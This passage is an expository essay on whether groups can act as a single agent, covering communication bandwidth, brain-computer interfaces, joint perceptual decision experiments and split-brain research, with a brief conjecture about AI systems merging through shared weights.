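# Communication between minds and whether a group can become a single agent

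## What would it mean for several minds to act as one?

Collective agency is a group's ability to act as a single agent with aims of its own. People attribute it to companies and states when they talk about what a firm wants or a country fears, and some biologists attribute it to ant colonies. How well a group can act as one depends partly on how its members communicate. Humans mostly use speech and writing, which are slow. Researchers have begun to link brains electronically, and AI systems can send each other the numbers they compute internally instead of sentences. The old philosophical question of whether a group can be a single agent is therefore now partly an engineering question about whether faster, more direct communication could turn many minds into one.

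Two strangers talking on the telephone are close to fully separate agents, since each has their own plans and either can hang up. Human speech carries about 39 bits of information per second in any language, a figure that the AI safety researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel cites in *Mindmeld*, a short online note.

The two halves of one brain are near the other end, and hardly anyone thinks of them as two people. The corpus callosum, a cable of nerve fibres, joins them. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) puts the number of fibres at 200 to 250 million. If each fibre carried one bit per second, the cable would carry about five million times as much information as the telephone conversation.

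Comparing the strangers with the halves of a brain cannot by itself show whether the five million or some other difference matters. Unlike the strangers, the halves also share a body, have developed side by side, and cannot lead separate lives.

### Agents, optimisers and channels

An agent is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by supposing that it chooses actions to reach a goal. A cat stalking a bird is an agent because, if you suppose that it wants the bird, you can guess which way it will turn when the bird hops left. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, the philosopher Christian List (2015) describes an agent as having states that represent how things are (its "beliefs"), states that represent how it would like things to be (its "desires"), and some ability to act on the two together. Even a thermostat might qualify, since it registers the temperature, has a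 target and can switch on the heating. List notes that we gain little by viewing a thermostat this way, because a plain mechanical explanation is available. Likewise, calling a crowd an agent is useful only if it helps someone predict what the crowd will do.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns the idea of several minds acting as one into a formal test. Under this test, a group counts as an agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. A group that passes is a collective agent, and the individual minds or systems in it are its members. A collective agent doesn't need a leader, and the paper's examples of teams without one include an improvising jazz ensemble and a school of fish avoiding a predator.

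"Single optimiser" is a stricter term. It means a system that an observer can model as choosing whatever scores highest on one utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For a commuter who cares only about speed, the function could give a 30-minute trip a score of −30 and a 45-minute trip a lower score of −45.

Many agents fall short of that. A diner might pick soup over salad, salad over fish, and fish over soup. The diner clearly wants a meal, and a waiter who knows these habits could predict every order. Yet no utility function fits, because soup would need a higher number than salad, salad a higher number than fish, and fish a higher number than soup. At the other extreme, a function that gives every outcome the same number is compatible with any behaviour and, as Jørgensen and colleagues point out, yields no useful prediction.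 It is therefore easy to find some utility function that a group "maximises", but the function also has to rule out some behaviour.

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Learning which of eight doors hides a prize takes three bits, since each answer halves the number of doors left. Bandwidth is the number of bits per second that a channel can carry, whether or not the receiver uses them.

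An interface is whatever turns one member's internal state into a message, and the message into a change in another member. On the telephone, it includes the handset, the speaker's skill in putting a thought into words, and the listener's skill in getting a thought back out. A good interface can convey a lot through a narrow channel. Cochlear implants stimulate the auditory nerve through only 16 to 22 electrodes, according to Sotala and Valpola, yet many recipients can follow everyday speech without watching the speaker's face. Even a wide channel conveys little if the interface is bad, as when someone who knows no Finnish tries to read a Finnish encyclopedia.

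### Four things "one mind" can mean

Someone who asks whether a group has become one mind may have any of these conditions in view:

1. The members pool their information, so that what one has observed, all can use.
2. The members decide jointly on the basis of that pool, instead of each deciding alone.
3. One goal ranks the outcomes for the group as a whole.
4. There is one subject of experience: it feels like something to be the group, over and above what it feels like to be each member.

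A group can share information, goals or decisions without sharing all three. Two chess players see the same board and have watched the same moves, so they have the same information about the position, but they decide separately and want opposite results. Two rescuers searching neighbouring valleys without radios have the same goal, but neither knows what the other has found. The parties in a coalition government may share all their information and accept a binding vote while still wanting quite different things for the country.

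List distinguishes joint agency from group agency. Two people carrying a piano downstairs are an example of joint agency. They need intentions that fit together, but we don't have to suppose that the pair has beliefs and desires of its own. Shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket at the same time have neither kind of agency.

*Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) describes a stranger example, an experiment in which three monkeys used a brain interface to steer a marker towards a moving target. All three got a treat when the marker reached it. Each monkey controlled only two of the three axes, so none could solve the task alone, and none knew that the others existed. Their rewards were aligned and their signals produced one movement, but no monkey had access to what another knew. The paper uses the case against well-known philosophical accounts of acting together, such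 as Michael Bratman's and John Searle's, which require each participant to have some intention of the form "we will do this". The monkeys had no such intention, yet it still seems natural to say that they solved the task as a group.

The goal that ranks outcomes for a group need not be one that any member holds. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of a market, to which people might ascribe agency although its buyers and sellers have different objectives. Corporations are a more familiar example. List remarks that they often fit the economist's picture of a rational utility maximiser better than most people do, yet many of their employees presumably work there for the salary.

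Pooling, joint decision and a common goal concern what a group can work out and do. Whether the group has experiences is a separate question. List distinguishes awareness, which is having information available for use, from experience, which is there being something it feels like to be that system. Awareness in groups is not mysterious. It makes sense to ask what the FBI was aware of during an investigation, and List compares a university that shuts its offices for the holidays and responds only to emergencies to someone asleep. List argues tentatively that group agents have no experiences. The argument relies on integrated information theory, a disputed theory that ties consciousness to how far a physical system integrates information. Kramer's *What it might be like to be a group agent* approaches the dispute from the other side. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had already argued that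 the United States, taken as a whole, may well be conscious.

Writers on merged minds tend to distinguish sharing goals or information from sharing conscious experience. Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* argues that a society of people joined by technology could be desirable. According to Lyreskog and colleagues, the paper measures how far a society has become a hivemind on two scales, the pursuit of common goals and shared sensation. A society could score high on either and low on the other. Sotala and Valpola imagine brains that share every memory but, depending on how engineers connect them, still run several conscious processes at once. If that is possible, even sharing all information would not determine how many conscious subjects there are.

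### Is it the channel, or the goals and the rules?

Cells, organisms, companies, ideologies and empires either stay individuals or merge into a superorganism. Gietelink Oldenziel thinks the outcome depends most on communication bandwidth and copy fidelity, meaning how exactly one unit can reproduce its contents in another. "At some point, mere communication becomes a literal melding of minds," he writes. AI systems differ from humans by many orders of magnitude on both counts, since they can send each other their weights (the numbers fixed by training) or their activations (the numbers they compute while running). He thinks it quite plausible that AIs left alone will tend to merge.

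He offers this conjecture in a few sentences, without experimental evidence, and qualifies it. The best fibre-optic cables carry up to 10 terabits per second, but he calls that probably a wild overestimate for communication between AIs. A system could more plausibly process something in the range of megabits per second, and one model's activations may not transfer well to another, though training could help. Even one megabit per second would be about 25,000 times the rate of speech.

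Sotala and Valpola, in a paper they present as speculative, offer some reasons why exchanging more bits might make a group more like one agent, and not merely better informed. One is that conversation works only when somebody knows what to bring up. Suppose that a phenomenon in economics is linked to one in physics, and that noticing the link takes deep knowledge of both fields. An economist and a physicist could find it by talking, but only if they first suspected that the long explanation would be worth their time. Two joined brains might notice the link without first suspecting it was there. Another reason is that members of a large group are tempted to do less than their share, and Sotala and Valpola suggest that merging could help bring each member's desires into line with the group's.

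Their account of attention also supports the case for the channel. When a region of the cortex could represent its input in several ways, signals from neighbouring regions favour some representations over others, and the one with the most support wins. Since every region does this to the others, they tend to settle on the same object or event. On that model, the exchange of signals itself resolves the conflict, without a separate part of the brain to make the decision. A cable wide enough to carry the signals therefore also supplies much of the decision procedure.

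The rival view is that goals and rules for deciding matter more than the channel. Christine Korsgaard gave a version of it in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), a reply to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who had argued that nothing deep makes someone the same person over time. Korsgaard grants this for the sake of argument and says that a person's unity comes from the need to act. If the two halves of your brain disagreed about what to do and each sent its own orders to your limbs, the two sides of your body would try to do different things, and neither half would get what it wanted. Because they share one body, they must reach a decision somehow. On this account, a person is one agent because such conflicts are settled by some principle or way of choosing that the person identifies with.

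She extends the point to groups by contrasting a nation with a state. A nation, as she uses the word, is a people with a common history and traditions. It becomes a state when its citizens adopt a way of resolving conflicts and making plans, and give certain people or bodies the authority to decide. The difference doesn't depend on how much the citizens communicate, since they could talk constantly and still have no way of making decisions together.

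Other writers emphasize what the members want. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers software copies of human brains and describes superorganisms as groups of them whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the whole. Members could have that motive even if communication between them were slow. Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, lists decent bandwidth among the conditions cooperative values need in order to evolve, along with roughly equal power, gains from dealing with one another, ways of preventing cheating, and a memory of who did what. Beren also considers merging, in which two AIs might skip the bargaining and combine into something that pursues a joint utility function. In that case, "agent" would refer to a point on a spectrum.

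The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Copy fidelity, one of Gietelink Oldenziel's two variables, is not really a property of communication. A perfect copy of a mind has the same wants as well as the same knowledge, so copying is already one way to arrive at a common goal. Shulman's self-sacrificing groups also consist of related copies. Korsgaard, in turn, gives communication a role. Patients with a surgically cut corpus callosum usually behave as one person in daily life, and she explains this by other routes between the halves of the brain. When one half turns the neck to look at something, for example, the other feels the tug and looks too. She writes that two people who can communicate may likewise become a single agent for the purposes of a given activity, without having a common subject of experience. She also allows that with different technology the human body might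 no longer be the basic unit of action.

If bandwidth matters most in making a group act as one agent, then widening the channel between members should make the group behave more like one agent, even when its members began with different aims. If goals and rules matter more, a thin channel should be enough for members who want the same thing and have a settled way to decide, while a wide channel between rivals should leave them better informed but still rivals.

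## How much does the channel between people limit what a group can do?

The figure of 39 bits per second for speech comes from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019). The researchers recorded 170 people reading aloud in 17 languages, using 15 texts with the same meaning in each. They used separate written sources to estimate how much information a syllable carries, which depends on how hard it is to guess from the syllable before it in the same word. A Vietnamese syllable carries about 8 bits and a Basque one about 4.8. People tend to speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information, so bits per second vary less across languages than either syllables per second or bits per syllable. The standard deviation of the information rate was about 5 bits per second.

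A faster channel would help a group only if its members could keep up with it, and there is some evidence that they could not.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects measurements of how fast people take in information or act on it, in tasks from typing to video games. Most are near 10 bits per second.

Their main example is a skilled typist copying a handwritten page at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that makes ten keystrokes a second. If a keyboard had 32 keys and the typist were equally likely to press any of them, each keystroke would carry five bits. But English is much more predictable than that. Anyone who has read "elepha" knows what comes next, so the last two letters of the word carry almost no information. Zheng and Meister therefore count about one bit per character:

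2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Meister also illustrated the result for The Transmitter by saying that the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Picking one of them takes about ten bits.

One bit per character is a little low for human readers. *Information Theory and Language*, a survey of recent work, describes an experiment in which 683 people made more than 100,000 guesses at the next character of English texts. It reports that the guesses implied about 1.4 bits per character, or 1.22 counting only the best guessers' trials, and that current language models get the figure down to just above 1. At 1.4 bits per character, the typist would be working at 14 bits per second instead of 10, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact rate.

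The same method gives about 13 bits per second for an English lecture at a comfortable 160 words a minute, a third of what Coupé and colleagues found. The gap comes mainly from how much the listener is assumed to predict. Coupé and colleagues allow only for prediction from the previous syllable in the same word. A real listener also knows the grammar, the topic and what the speaker said a moment ago, and can probably guess "pepper" after "could you pass the salt and". So 39 bits per second is closer to the rate at which the sounds arrive, while 13 is closer to the rate at which a competent listener learns something new.

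Zheng and Meister's best evidence that slow fingers and tongues do not set the limit comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The contestant first studies the cube, then puts on the blindfold and solves it from memory. Singling out one arrangement from all the possible ones takes about 65 bits, and one record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. If the hands were the bottleneck, looking should have taken a much smaller part of the 12.78 seconds the whole attempt took. Memory champions are not much faster. One memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits per second, and another memorised a string of ones and zeros at about 5. Reading is among the fastest activities on Zheng and Meister's list, at 28 to 45 bits per second.

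The senses take in far more information than people put out. Each eye has about six million colour-sensitive cells, and each cell can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion. The optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits per second, so the retina discards most of the signal before it leaves the eye. Zheng and Meister compare roughly a billion bits per second coming in with ten going out and get a ratio of 100 million, which they say nobody has explained. Xie and Alanwar (2026) compare several such estimates in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* and consider them accurate to about a factor of ten.

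### What the ten leaves out

The calculation ignores how hard the typist strikes each key, because that makes no difference to the text. It also ignores the muscles that keep the typist upright. Xie and Alanwar report that the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that unconscious control of movement occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

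This matters for groups because people can coordinate in both ways. Two people carrying a piano downstairs adjust to each other's pushes and pulls without putting them into words. The limit of 10 may not apply to that, but it does seem to apply when they discuss whether to move the piano.

The measure also counts only the outcome of thinking. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 32 legal moves has produced five bits, however much went on in the player's head. A low rate of output therefore does not establish how much a mind could communicate by means other than its own behaviour.

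### Would a cable between brains be faster?

Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink exists to build a high-bandwidth interface to the brain, because communicating through one's fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for people's feeling that their inner life is far richer than anything they can express. They suggest that we feel this way because we could think any of a thousand thoughts in the next second, and we mistake this for thinking them all. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would be enough.

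Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives a more detailed account of where the extra bandwidth would go. The word "bandwidth" can refer to three different quantities:

1. How much neural activity the device can record or stimulate. This depends on the number of electrodes and how finely they resolve the signals in space and time.
2. How many different brain states a computer can tell apart in the recording, or bring about by stimulation.
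3. How fast a person can use, confirm and express those states.

Adding electrodes to an implant gives a decoder more information about a person, but it doesn't directly increase how much that person communicates. Suppose an implant records from a diner who is reading a menu. It might pick up activity related to soup, salad, hunger and annoyance with the waiter, and a good decoder might separate all four. But a word can become active in the language system as one of several candidates, and someone can prepare a movement and then cancel it. The diner hasn't communicated an order until they settle on soup and accept "soup" as the order. Better decoding can even add to the diner's work, since there are more candidates to accept or reject.

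Jiang expects better implants to bring large gains at first, then smaller ones. An implant can bypass a damaged nerve, correct errors and predict the next word so the user has fewer choices to make. After that, the limit is increasingly how quickly the person forms an intention. More electrodes would still help, because recovering even a slow intention from noisy activity spread across the brain may take an enormous amount of recording. They could also let a paralysed person control the force and path of a robotic arm instead of choosing between left, right and stop.

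Receiving information directly from another brain is also difficult. A pianist's skill depends on the pianist's hands, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, so copying activity from the pianist's cortex into another person's would not make that person a pianist. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts and abstract ideas into a brain, the things members of a group would most often want to exchange.

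The case for much faster links between people starts from how badly speech conveys understanding. A mathematician who has spent years on a subject can't transfer that understanding directly to a student, who has to rebuild it from a textbook. Suppose engineers had hardware that could read and stimulate very large numbers of neurons. They could show someone known sights and sounds, and train a model to translate between these and the person's brain activity. They could then train the model to predict what the person would say or write some seconds later. Finally, they could connect two people through a shared translator while the two kept talking. If the sender thought of a cello and the receiver got the impression of a violin, they could correct the mistake aloud, and the translator and both brains would learn from the correction. On this view, people should do far better with such a link,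 since they already do remarkably well with a channel as poor as speech.

Nobody has built such a link, but speech implants give some idea of what can be read from the brain today. They record brain activity as a paralysed person tries to speak and turn it into text or a synthetic voice. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, describes one system that produced 62 words a minute with a 125,000-word vocabulary and got 23.8 percent of them wrong, and another that reached 78 words a minute with 25 percent wrong. For comparison, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* puts smartphone typing at 36 words a minute and natural conversation at about 160.

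The newest results are much more accurate. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, published in June 2026, follows a man with the motor neuron disease ALS who used an implant at home for nearly two years without researchers present. He communicated almost two million words and kept a full-time job. When researchers asked him to say words shown on a screen, the implant decoded more than 99 percent of them correctly, again with a vocabulary of 125,000. His average speed was 56 words a minute. By Zheng and Meister's method, that is a little under 5 bits per second, and the faster system's 78 words a minute is 6.5. Ordinary talk is about twice as fast as the faster system.

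Better implants have greatly reduced errors but are not yet faster than speech. This fits Jiang's account, but it is weak evidence for a permanent limit. The devices decode attempts to speak, so they can't go faster than those attempts, which the users' illness may slow. Testing the optimistic view would require a device that reads ideas the person has not yet put into words.

The disagreement is about whether people have a faster stream of thought that another person could use. Jiang calls the size of this stream an open empirical question. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person does, so there are plenty of signals to read. But the cube solvers were slow even when they only had to look at the cube, which suggests that a receiver who has to notice and remember a message would be slow too.

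A link could avoid that limit by carrying signals without anyone noticing or consenting to them, as the fibres between the halves of a brain do. We can't use measurements of typing or talking to estimate how fast such a link might be. People also couldn't use it to tell each other things, because neither person would be choosing what to send.

### What two people gain by talking

Even with a fast channel, a group may also fail to use what its members know because they send each other the wrong information. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied this in *Optimally interacting minds*, using a task simple enough for exact predictions. Two people watched two displays, one after the other, each showing six striped patches in a circle for 85 milliseconds. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and the task was to say which display contained it.

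Each person answered privately. If they disagreed, they talked for as long as they liked, gave a joint answer, and then learned whether it was correct. Bahrami and colleagues varied the contrast and measured how quickly the answers improved as the odd patch became easier to see. They used this rate as the sensitivity of each person and of the pair. Someone with a sensitivity of 0.5 needs twice the difference in contrast to be right as often as someone with a sensitivity of 1.

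How sensitive the pair can be depends on what the partners tell each other. In the simplest model, they share only their answers and toss a coin when they disagree, which gives the average of their two sensitivities, (s₁ + s₂)/2. In another, they learn from experience who is better and always follow that person, so the pair is exactly as sensitive as its better member. In the remaining two models, they share information about the evidence.

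Let c be the true difference in contrast, positive if the odd patch was in the second display and negative if it was in the first. Each person's impression of c is off by a random error of typical size 1/s, where s is the person's sensitivity, so a more sensitive person makes smaller errors.

Suppose that the partners share only their confidence. Bahrami and colleagues define this as a person's impression divided by the typical size of that person's errors, which is the same as multiplying it by s. The pair adds up the two confidences and goes by whether the total is positive or negative. The true signal contributes c × (s₁ + s₂) to the total. Each person's confidence now has an error of typical size 1, and two independent errors of size 1 combine to one of size √2. Dividing signal by error gives a joint sensitivity of

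(s₁ + s₂)/√2.

Suppose instead that they share both the raw impression and how reliable it is. They can then do what a brain does when it combines sight with touch, and weight each impression by the square of its owner's sensitivity. The signal becomes c × (s₁² + s₂²) and the error √(s₁² + s₂²), so the joint sensitivity is

√(s₁² + s₂²).

Here is what the four models predict for three pairs:

| Sensitivities of the partners | Toss a coin | Follow the better partner | Share confidence only | Share impression and reliability |
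|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| 1 and 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.04 |

Two equally sensitive partners lose nothing by sharing only their confidence instead of their impressions and how reliable each one is. If their sensitivities are 1 and 0.6, sharing only confidence makes the pair about 3 percent less sensitive. At 1 and 0.3, the pair does worse than the better partner would alone. The weaker partner's confidence adds as much error to the total as the stronger partner's but less than a third as much signal, and the message doesn't include the reliability information needed to give it less weight. If the partners also knew how reliable each impression was, they would give the weaker partner's impression a weight of 0.09 and the stronger partner's a weight of 1, and the weaker partner would still help a little.

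The point at which talking starts to hurt follows directly. The pair falls below its better member when (s₁ + s₂)/√2 is less than s₁. Multiplying by √2 and dividing by s₁ turns this into

s₂/s₁ < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41.

If your partner is less than about 41 percent as sensitive as you are, the two of you should do worse together than you would alone, even if you both report your confidence honestly and accurately.

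In the first experiment, 15 pairs with fairly similar sensitivities did better together than their better members did alone. That ruled out the coin-flip model and the model in which pairs follow the better partner, but the two remaining models make almost the same predictions for similar partners. So in a second experiment, with 11 pairs, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added visual noise to one partner's display, to both or to neither, at random on each trial. When both had the same amount of noise, the pairs still gained from talking. When only one had noise, the pairs didn't reliably gain, and most pairs in which one partner was less than 0.4 times as sensitive as the other did worse than their better member. The confidence model fitted these results, while the model in which partners share both impressions and reliability predicted better performance than the pairs achieved.

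Two further experiments tested the effects of talking and of learning the right answer separately. In fourteen pairs, the members could see each other's choices and were told the correct answer but couldn't talk, and the pairs did no better than their better members. Eleven pairs could talk but never learned whether they were right, and they still did better than their better members.

Bahrami and colleagues could not rule out that the partners conveyed both the impression and its reliability and then combined them badly. They thought this unlikely because they never observed a pair reporting the two separately.

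### Faster channels and misjudged confidence

A direct physical connection made these decisions faster but no better. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* (Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel, 2019) used nearly the same task but did not let the partners speak. Each partner held a handle, and motors linked the handles so that each could feel the other push. They answered jointly by moving a shared cursor left or right. Partners signalled confidence by moving early and pushing hard. In 88.5 percent of cases, the final choice matched the direction in which a handle first left a small central zone, and the partner who got their way had typically pushed harder.

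The pairs took an average of 2.9 seconds to decide jointly between two possible answers, compared with 13.9 seconds for five of the groups that had talked in the earlier research. Pushing was faster, but the pairs' accuracy followed the same formula as when people talked. Partners with similar sensitivities were more accurate than their better member, while those with a sensitivity ratio below 0.4 were less accurate. Pezzulo and colleagues note that talking can convey much more than pushing and may be necessary for open-ended questions.

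The talkers also had enough bandwidth. In 13.9 seconds of continuous speech at 39 bits per second, two people could exchange more than 500 bits, and they only had to settle one yes-or-no question. But they failed to convey how reliable each person's confidence was.

Pairs can sometimes decide better through a channel that carries much less information than conversation. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which the same partner always had the noisy display, which made the difference in skill obvious. Fifteen pairs who talked did significantly worse than their better member. In another 15 pairs, the partners could not talk, but each moved a marker up to five steps left or right to show their answer and how sure they were. The marker had ten possible positions, so it could carry at most about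 3.3 bits. These pairs did about as well as their better member, and significantly better than the pairs who talked. One suggested explanation is that people in conversation treat their partner's opinion as about as reliable as their own, perhaps out of politeness or because the weaker partner wants to contribute.

When both partners saw equally clear displays, though, talking worked well, and pairs who also had to use the marker gained less than pairs who only talked.

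Talking seems to have a greater advantage when people can give reasons. A person can explain why they think Canberra is the capital of Australia, and their partner can judge the explanation, but there is much less to say about why a grey patch looked slightly brighter. In *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) gave general knowledge questions to 105 pairs. Participants answered some alone, some after seeing their partner's answer and confidence rating, and some after a discussion. Discussion gave the most accurate answers overall. Pairs with at least one habitually confident member gained more from discussion than from seeing the ratings, whereas two habitually unconfident people gained equally from both.

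Confidence is also a poor guide when it doesn't match accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Asher Koriat in which pairs kept relying on the more confident answer even when confidence was misleading, and so did worse than individuals. Someone who is confident about everything can dominate a pair without being right more often. In some studies, working together made people more confident in their answers but no more accurate.

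### From pairs to large groups

If everyone in a group of n people has a direct link to everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 links, because each person has n − 1 links and each link is shared by two people. Two people need one link, ten need 45 and a hundred need 4,950.

The benefits grow much more slowly. For n equally sensitive people with independent errors, both formulas above extend to a joint sensitivity √n times that of one person. A hundred people could therefore be at best ten times as sensitive as one, using almost five thousand links. In an earlier experiment by Sorkin and colleagues, which Bahrami and colleagues review, accuracy rose more slowly with group size than the ideal formula predicts.

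Each person's attention is also limited. If you divided an eight-hour day equally among 99 colleagues, each would get less than five minutes, and you would have no time for other work. Extra telephones wouldn't help. Zheng and Meister point out that people at a noisy party can pick out any one conversation but can't follow all of them, even though their ears receive them all. A meeting needs fewer separate conversations because one speaker can address everyone at once, but if 100 people get equal turns, each can speak for only 36 seconds an hour.

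A hierarchy greatly reduces the number of links. If one person leads ten managers, each manager leads ten supervisors and each supervisor leads ten workers, the group has 1,111 people and 1,110 links. Linking everyone directly would take 616,605. No one deals regularly with more than 11 others, and a message can get between any two people in at most six steps. A hierarchy can also settle who decides when people disagree, the part of agency that Korsgaard thought communication alone could not supply.

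The drawback is that most of what people know never reaches the top. If each of the thousand workers could report 13 bits per second and the person at the top could take in only 13, supervisors and managers would have to drop at least 99.9% of the information along the way. They must therefore guess what will matter to someone who knows less about the details than they do. They may also drop how confident each worker was, which is the information Bahrami's pairs needed most. A worker's "the bridge is probably fine, but I only saw one side" can easily become "the bridge is fine" two levels up, and the person at the top then can't tell how little weight to give it.

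## What happens when brains are separated or joined?

In Bahrami's experiments, researchers changed how separate people could communicate, whereas neurosurgeons have cut connections within a single brain. To treat severe epilepsy, they have cut the corpus callosum so that seizures can't spread through it from one hemisphere to the other. In some patients they also cut smaller bundles of nerve fibers nearby. Deeper structures such as the brain stem stay whole, so even a "split" brain is still partly connected.

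The neuroscientist Roger Sperry (1977) recalls in *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness* that clinical reports from the early 1940s described no consistent change in behaviour after the operation. Experiments on animals then showed that each hemisphere could learn on its own. In one, a monkey with a split brain looked through polarising filters that showed each hemisphere a different picture in the same place. From the same series of choices, one hemisphere learned that picking circles brought food, and the other learned that picking crosses did.

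### What each half could report

Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga designed tests for human patients that sent information to one hemisphere at a time. Each hemisphere sees what lies on the opposite side of the point a person is looking at, and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people only the left hemisphere can speak. A typical test went like this:

1. The patient looked at a dot in the middle of a screen.
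2. The experimenter flashed a word or picture to one side of the dot, too briefly for the patient to look towards it.
3. The patient said what had appeared.
4. The patient also answered by hand, for example by drawing it or picking out a matching object.

Patients could name the picture when it was on the right. When it was on the left, they typically said they had seen nothing, yet the left hand picked out the correct object. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient known as Joe, whose left hand drew a cowboy hat after the word "Texas" appeared on the left. His spoken comments gave no sign that he knew why. Touch gives similar results. According to *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), a patient can't name a comb held in the left hand but will run it through their hair if asked to use it.

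The hemispheres also failed to combine what they had seen. When patient J.W. saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a sausage in a bun.

Emotions did cross over. Sperry used a contact lens that blocked half of the visual field to show photographs to the right hemisphere alone. When patients unexpectedly saw pictures of themselves, the feeling soon affected their tone of voice, but they could only describe what they saw as something like "something nice". If the experimenter let them keep guessing, they might eventually ask "Was it me?" The right hemisphere heard the question and recognised the answer, and its reaction was enough for the left to settle on it, even though the signal conveyed little more than "warmer" or "colder".

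Sperry concluded that the operation leaves two conscious minds in one skull. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay wanted stronger evidence, namely that each half valued things and set goals in its own way. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, looked for this in a boy known as P.S., whose right hemisphere couldn't speak but could spell with Scrabble tiles. They asked him aloud what he would pick, but flashed the key word, "job", only to his right hemisphere. He spelled out "automobile race". When asked to answer in speech, he said "draftsman".

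P.S. also rated words for how much he liked them. In the first session, the right hemisphere's ratings were consistently more negative than the left's. About a month later, with a different list and scale, the hemispheres gave the same rating to 12 of 16 words and differed by more than one step on only one, "dope". LeDoux and colleagues found the agreement unsurprising because the hemispheres had shared the same experiences. They also noticed that P.S. was calm on the day the hemispheres agreed and hard to manage on the day they didn't, but two sessions are too few to establish a pattern.

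P.S. had unusual language abilities, so his case shows what is possible, not what is typical. Still, it bears on whether being a single agent depends more on communication or on shared goals. After the connection between his hemispheres was cut, they still had similar goals because of their shared past, but those goals could now diverge.

### The challenge to the classic account

Forty years later, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, tested two patients whose corpus callosum surgeons had cut completely. As expected, the patients could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But they could say whether something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and report its position, orientation and identity far more often than chance, whether they answered with either hand or in words. This was also true when they were confident of their answers, which the researchers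 took as a sign that they had consciously seen the object. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery splits perception without creating a second perceiver.

Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) offered three other explanations in *Unifying control over the body*. Either hemisphere may be able to steer either arm well enough to point. Rough information about position may cross through deeper parts of the brain. The hemispheres may also signal to each other through behaviour, known as cross-cueing. For example, one might move an eye or slightly tense a facial muscle, and the other could learn to read the movement.

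An older experiment shows why cross-cueing is hard to rule out. A patient called L.B. could name any digit from 2 to 9 flashed to his right hemisphere, but took longer for larger digits. He said he counted silently until one number "stood out". From his answers alone, an observer would have thought that his speaking hemisphere had seen the digit. Volz and colleagues also cite evidence that the halves can work in parallel. Split-brain patients found a target among other shapes about twice as fast when the display was divided between the left and right sides, but dividing it did not help people with intact brains.

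Pinto's group replied that patients have little reason to develop elaborate cues, because in daily life they can move their eyes and show both hemispheres everything. The group also estimated that such a cue carries at most about one bit, too little for most of their tasks. This estimate is open to doubt because L.B. distinguished eight digits, which takes three bits, though he needed extra time.

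In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto, Villa and colleagues then asked one of the two patients, DDC, whether two shapes were the same. He did better than chance when both shapes were on the same side, but was guessing when they were on opposite sides. He didn't notice that he was guessing, and gave his highest confidence rating on 52 percent of those trials, compared with 21 percent of the same-side trials.

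In a second experiment, DDC saw a square or circle, then a symbol that told him to report the shape or ignore it. This time he could combine information from the two sides. The researchers suggest that surgery cut a fast, automatic route through the corpus callosum but left a slower route for deliberate thought. If so, his hemispheres could still exchange information, but they no longer automatically shared what each one saw.

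De Haan and colleagues, a group with members from both camps, agree that the split-brain patients tested so far can detect and locate a flash anywhere in view. When patients in the early tests said they saw "nothing", they may have meant that they couldn't tell what they had seen. The group also agreed that the evidence was too weak to settle whether consciousness itself divides.

Few patients are left to study because the operation has become rare. Pinto planned to test more patients to see whether the findings held up, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017). Tests on a newer group of patients have since produced results much closer to the classic ones.

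### How much connection is enough?

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely with one, BT, who had about a centimetre left at the back. The researchers expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides, since the remaining part, the splenium, is known for carrying visual signals. They expected him to be unable to combine what he felt on the two sides.

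He succeeded at everything. These are the numbers of correct answers on three tasks that require the hemispheres to exchange information:

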